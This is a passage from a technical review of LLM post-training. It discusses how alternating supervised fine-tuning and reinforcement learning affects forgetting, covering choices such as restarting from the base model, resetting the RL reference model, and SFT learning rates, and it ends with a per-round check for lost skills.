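| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.6 | 30.6 | 32.6 |
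| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | about 71.5 | 78.1 | about 71.5 (LUFFY) |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.1 | 51.4 | 53.6 |

Weak baselines probably explain much of the advantage in the first two rows. Limozin and colleagues' corrected runs of SFT followed by RL averaged 58.9 and 57.0 percent on comparable sets of tests, more than either combined method.

The number of available demonstrations also matters. ReLIFT used 8,640 and CHORD used 5,000, so these methods may still be the better choice when good demonstrations are scarce. With hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, a model can learn more from a long SFT phase than it could discover through RL.

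The source of the data may explain why SFT helped so little in the vision-language study. The solutions came from the same Qwen model that was being trained, but after it had undergone SFT on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Their style was still foreign to the original model, which never wrote "wait" on one of the tests but wrote it about 249,000 times after SFT on these solutions. In the other studies in the table, the demonstrations came directly from DeepSeek-R1. None of the five studies interleaves RL with SFT on the run's own trajectories alone, so they do not show how often a developer should switch when the SFT data are close to on-policy.

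Most of these studies test only reasoning, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. Lv and colleagues report that Hybrid Post-Training solved 58 problems on MATH-500 that GRPO missed and missed 15 that GRPO solved, which they interpret as less catastrophic forgetting. But the count compares two finished models rather than one model before and after training. Ma and colleagues add tests of science, general knowledge and programming, on which ReLIFT beat both versions of SFT followed by RL. These results mainly show how well training transferred, since the starting model scored only 24.9 percent on MMLU-Pro and so had little ability on that test to lose.

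An instruction-tuned model has more to lose, but Zhang and colleagues report that theirs started at only 24.7 percent on MMLU-Pro. Ma and colleagues measured 53.1 percent for the same model, so the lower score probably reflects the required answer format. Compared with 53.1 percent, CHORD with a declining μ lost about 10 points and RL alone lost 7, while CHORD with token weights gained 3. These differences are approximate because the two studies used different prompts, but they suggest that a gradual transition from SFT to RL does not by itself protect general knowledge, and that limiting the effect of individual tokens helps more.

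## Stability over many rounds

A loss that is hard to notice after one round can become serious when developers repeat the cycle. If each round of RL and SFT preserves 97 percent of an old skill, 86 percent remains after five rounds (0.97⁵) and 74 percent after ten. But if each round also restores a fifth of what is missing, 92 percent remains after five rounds, and the level never drops below 89 percent.

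Real losses are less regular. In ACLArena's four stages, mathematics barely declined in one stage and collapsed in the next. But the example shows why testing each checkpoint only against the previous one isn't enough. If a model starts at 80 percent accuracy on a 500-question test and loses 3 percent of its accuracy each round, its score after one round is 77.6 percent. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.6 points, so the drop looks like noise. After five rounds the score is 68.7 percent, a drop of about four standard errors. Comparing each checkpoint with the best earlier score, as unrecovered loss does, reveals the decline sooner.

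Few published runs repeat a full round of SFT and RL three times or more. DeepSeek-R1 went through both twice. HY-Embodied-0.5 alternates them, but its developers don't report how often. FrogNano's five iterations had no SFT between them. Cai and colleagues alternated SFT and RL three times, but they used only twenty problems per round and relied on a teacher's solutions. Most evidence on repetition therefore comes from loops that sample, filter and fine-tune without policy-gradient RL, or from long RL runs without SFT.

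### Restarting from the base model or continuing

Each SFT phase can start from the original weights θ₀ or from the latest weights θ_{r−1}. With D_r as the data from round r, the options are

restarting: θ_r = SFT(θ₀; D_r)

continuing: θ_r = SFT(θ_{r−1}; D_r)

Continuing from the previous round's model keeps the gains of earlier rounds along with any damage, while restarting from the initial model discards both. After a restart, a skill from an earlier round survives only if the training data for the current round, D_r, demonstrates it.

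The Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* in 2022, is an early example of restarting from the original model in each round. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the team kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. Where the model failed, it tried again with the answer as a hint. The team then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the collected reasoning, restarting each time to avoid overfitting, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next dataset.

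Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one iteration. After 16 iterations, accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5 percent. Accuracy on GSM8K rose much more slowly, reaching 10.1 percent after 36 iterations without hints. Restarting also took more compute over time, because the team increased the number of training steps by 20 percent at each iteration. By the 30th iteration, training from scratch took 7,912 steps instead of the original 40, and the team stopped increasing the number.

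Resetting the weights at each iteration did not prevent all drift. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model's reasoning became less and less like the original worked examples unless those examples stayed in the prompt during sampling. Since every model started from the same weights, this change must have passed from one iteration to the next through the training data.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. In each iteration, the latest model generated 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. The team kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the base model on them. On the MATH benchmark, PaLM 2-L scored 41 percent after the second iteration and 41.9 percent after the third. A single iteration with three times as many solutions from the base model reached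 40.3 percent, so sampling again from an improved model helped slightly.

On the programming benchmark APPS, most of the gain came from the first iteration, and the second lowered the test score while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH. Restarting cannot prevent this kind of overfitting if every dataset covers the same problems.

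They also compared restarting with continuing by training the smaller PaLM 2-S* on APPS. The two methods scored similarly on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data. This suggests that restarting helps protect related skills, though the evidence comes from one model and one pair of tests.

### What Llama 2 lost, and what newer methods do

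Meta's 2023 work on its Llama 2 chat models shows that a model can get worse at one skill while improving overall. Meta trained each version by sampling several answers to each prompt, keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuning the base model on the chosen answers. At first, each version's data came only from the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry.

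Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the data and reported that this fixed the problem, but it published no scores. One would expect the regression after restarting on incomplete data. If the second version rarely wrote good rhymes, or the reward model did not score them highly, the third version had few good rhymes to learn from.

If every round contributes equally to the pooled data, the newest data make up only a fifth of the total by round five. Microsoft AI also found that trajectories from very early checkpoints lowered performance. Meta's method reduces these problems by keeping only the highest-scoring samples. However, if the reward model does not measure a skill, this selection will not favor samples that preserve it.

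Some newer methods start a round from the base model, and others continue from the latest weights. DeepSeek-R1 restarted from the base model for its second SFT phase. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) carries both student and teacher weights from round to round. The teacher is a running average of the student's weights over many steps, which filters out changes that do not persist. Each round, the teacher also writes new problems, and the method removes duplicates of earlier ones, which should reduce the overfitting seen on APPS. *EVO-WAM* (2026), a method for models that predict video and actions, continues from the latest weights but trains on the original data and the data retained from every round.

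Restarting seems most suitable when the dataset is large and broad enough to teach the model everything it needs, as R1's 800,000 samples largely were. Continuing is safer with a small dataset aimed at a few weaknesses, because a restarted model could not relearn its other skills from that data.

### Resetting the reference model during RL

In RL, a KL penalty may tie the policy to a fixed reference. As the policy moves away from the reference, the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes standard runs as stalling for this reason after a few hundred steps. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) introduced periodic resets, which replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clear the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each step.

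*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used this method in eight consecutive runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the first run, validation scores rose, then became unstable and fell. After a reset, scores rose again in the second run, which used the same settings. Later runs added instruction-following data, a penalty for responses that did not end properly, more samples per prompt and a longer context. The finished model's average pass@1 was 14.7 points higher than the starting model's in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

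The second run is the clearest evidence for resetting, because most later resets came with other changes. However, it doesn't show whether the new reference or the cleared optimiser made the difference. Resets also don't allow unlimited progress. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains from this kind of training shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or began to fall.

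Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to reset the reference. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see one of the best possible responses. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six samples, yet policy-gradient training makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough for the policy to approach the maximum reward is also too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare.

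Suppose a prompt has three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The table compares one plain gradient step of size 1 with the exact solution to KL-penalised RL at β = 1, which multiplies each response's probability by e^r and then rescales them all.

| | Best (reward 1) | Good (reward 0.9) | Failed (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5.0% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 0.725 |
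| One gradient step, no penalty | 4.7% | 79.3% | 16.0% | 0.760 |
| Penalised solution, fixed reference | 6.2% | 84.6% | 9.2% | 0.824 |
| Penalised solution, repeated 10 times with resets | 15.3% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 0.915 |
| Penalised solution, repeated 30 times with resets | 57.2% | 42.8% | 0.0% | 0.957 |

The gradient step favours the good response because the model samples it 15 times as often as the best one. The penalised solution raises the best response's share, but only to 6.2 percent if the reference stays fixed. Resetting the reference allows the share to keep rising.

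Huang and colleagues prove that resets preserve coverage for simplified policies whose pretrained features stay fixed, whereas a full language model's features change during training. The collapse in their construction also requires graded rewards. With a single prompt and rewards of only 0 or 1, the average reward equals the probability of a best response, so the average cannot rise while that probability falls. Partial credit, as in NVIDIA's coding tasks, makes the collapse possible even on a single prompt.

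### SFT settings that affect later phases

The learning rate of an SFT phase affects how much of the earlier model is preserved. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversations. At the same training loss, higher rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability. Higher rates also rotated the model's internal representations further from those of the base model.

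Their explanation is that doubling a step doubles the rotation but less than doubles the improvement in loss. Suppose, for example, that a step of size α rotates the representations by α and reduces the loss by α − α²/2. A step of 1 then produces 2 units of rotation per unit of improvement, while a step of 0.1 produces 1.05. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with about half the rotation.

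How much a model forgets also depends on the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts. In catastrophic overtraining, additional pre-training improves the base model but makes it perform worse after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training increases sharpness, and fine-tuning then causes more forgetting. If the same happens when developers lower the rate at the end of each SFT phase, repeated rounds could make a model increasingly prone to forgetting. The study did not test this, but a developer who continues from the latest weights could do so by comparing a decaying rate with a constant one.

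A checkpoint can also score well after SFT and then gain little from RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematics with SFT followed by GRPO. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in the score after RL. Repeating the same SFT data raised a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score before RL for up to four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score before RL but lowered its score after RL.

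The choice of examples had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores fastest during SFT but led to worse results after RL than training on solutions of varied length. The short solutions were closer to what the model already wrote, so data that resemble the model's own output may be easy to learn without preparing the model for harder problems.

Pass@64 after SFT predicted the score after RL better than pass@1 did. Its rank correlation with that score was 0.95 for the Llama model and 0.92 for the Mistral model, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for pass@1. Loss on held-out SFT examples predicted the score about as well, but Kang and colleagues note that it cannot be used to compare models trained on different datasets. Since each round produces new data, pass@64 is more practical for repeated training. The SFT solutions in this study came from stronger models, so the relationship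 may be different when a model is trained on its own trajectories.

### Slow changes to measure

Several properties can get worse over many rounds while the main score still rises. Developers can measure each one after every phase, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

| Property | Measurement | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Average next-token entropy over the model's own responses | A steady fall across rounds |
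| Coverage | Pass@64, with hard problems included | A fall while pass@1 rises |
| Response length | Average tokens, and the share of responses cut off | A jump without better scores |
| Distance from the base model | KL from the original model, per response | Faster growth without faster learning |
| Ability to learn further | Gain from a short RL trial on a reserved set of problems | Smaller gains while many problems remain unsolved |

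*Scaling Up RL* reports that raising the sampling temperature only delayed the decline in entropy, while a KL penalty gave more stable protection against it. Coverage does not always fall over repeated rounds. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested.

Response length is hard to interpret without the other measurements. In NVIDIA's first run, responses grew longer as scores improved, but in the third, they grew longer because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop.

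When a penalty's reference model is reset during training, the penalty covers only changes since the last reset, so distance from the base model needs to be measured separately. Suppose the base model uses a certain style in half its responses, and each round raises the log-odds of that style by 0.5. No round moves the policy more than about 0.03 nats from the previous one, but after five rounds the model uses the style 92 percent of the time and is 0.42 nats from the base model, 14 times as far as after one round. Developers can use this distance to decide when to run broader tests, although a large distance does not by itself mean that the model has lost skills.

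The RL trial measures the model's ability to learn further most directly, but it also takes the most compute. Each trial should use the same problems, number of steps and learning rate, and the developer should discard the resulting weights. A smaller gain is not alarming if the model already solves most of the reserved problems.

### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before a stage of training and one from after, on 12 public benchmarks divided into about 100 subdomains. They call forgetting moderate when the answers to 10 to 20 percent of questions change from right to wrong, after correction for guessing. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in knowledge and culture. Training base models to reason, by SFT or RL, caused similar forgetting and large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger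 models generally forgot less.

These losses are much smaller than in some controlled experiments. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured an average drop of 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU. Their model was trained on one narrow task, whereas developers of released models usually mix domains and tune their settings. Among released models, too, Harmon and colleagues found consistently high forgetting in OpenCodeReasoner, which was trained on a narrow range of data, and low to moderate forgetting in most OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broader mix.

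Developers also rarely publish a checkpoint that failed their own tests, so the released models are a favourable sample. They show what developers can achieve when they guard against the damage a careless phase can do, which the controlled studies measure.

The effect of model size is less certain. Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models may have lost more because they started with more knowledge.

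Even moderate forgetting would be serious if it compounded. A model that lost 15 percent of its knowledge in each of five rounds would keep only 44 percent of what it started with. But the pairs measure single stages, some of them very long, so they don't show how much a model loses per round.

### A check after each round

The following procedure separates lost skills from changes in format:

1. Before the first round, fix a set of test questions for every skill that matters, along with the prompts, sampling settings and token limit. Add questions for each new skill once the model has learned it.
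2. After each phase, count the questions that changed from right to wrong, compared with both the previous checkpoint and the best earlier one for that skill. For multiple-choice tests, subtract the changes expected from guessing.
3. Have a person or another model read the full responses to those questions. If the right answer is present but the grader missed it, the format has changed.
4. Repeat the remaining questions with a few worked examples in the prompt and a higher token limit. Correct answers now indicate a problem with following the format or finishing in time.
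5. Draw 64 samples for each question that is still wrong, and do the same with the earlier checkpoint. If correct solutions still appear but less often, the skill has become rare.
6. If they no longer appear, retrain a copy of the model briefly on half of the old material and test it on the other half. Give the same training to a checkpoint from before the model learned the skill. If the current model recovers much faster, it has kept part of the skill.

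For step 2, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a) · (1 − b) / (k − 1)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent on a four-option test, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 percent. If 14 percent of the questions changed from right to wrong and 4 percent changed the other way, the corrected forgetting is 12 percent. The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, so it is only approximate for a model that prefers certain letters.

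Each result calls for a different repair. A few examples in the next SFT set can correct a format. Restoring a skill the model rarely shows takes successful trajectories from a checkpoint that still performs it well, or more samples per prompt in the next RL phase. If the model has lost the skill altogether, RL alone is unlikely to bring it back, and the developer must distill from an older checkpoint or restart from one, which is possible only if older checkpoints were kept.
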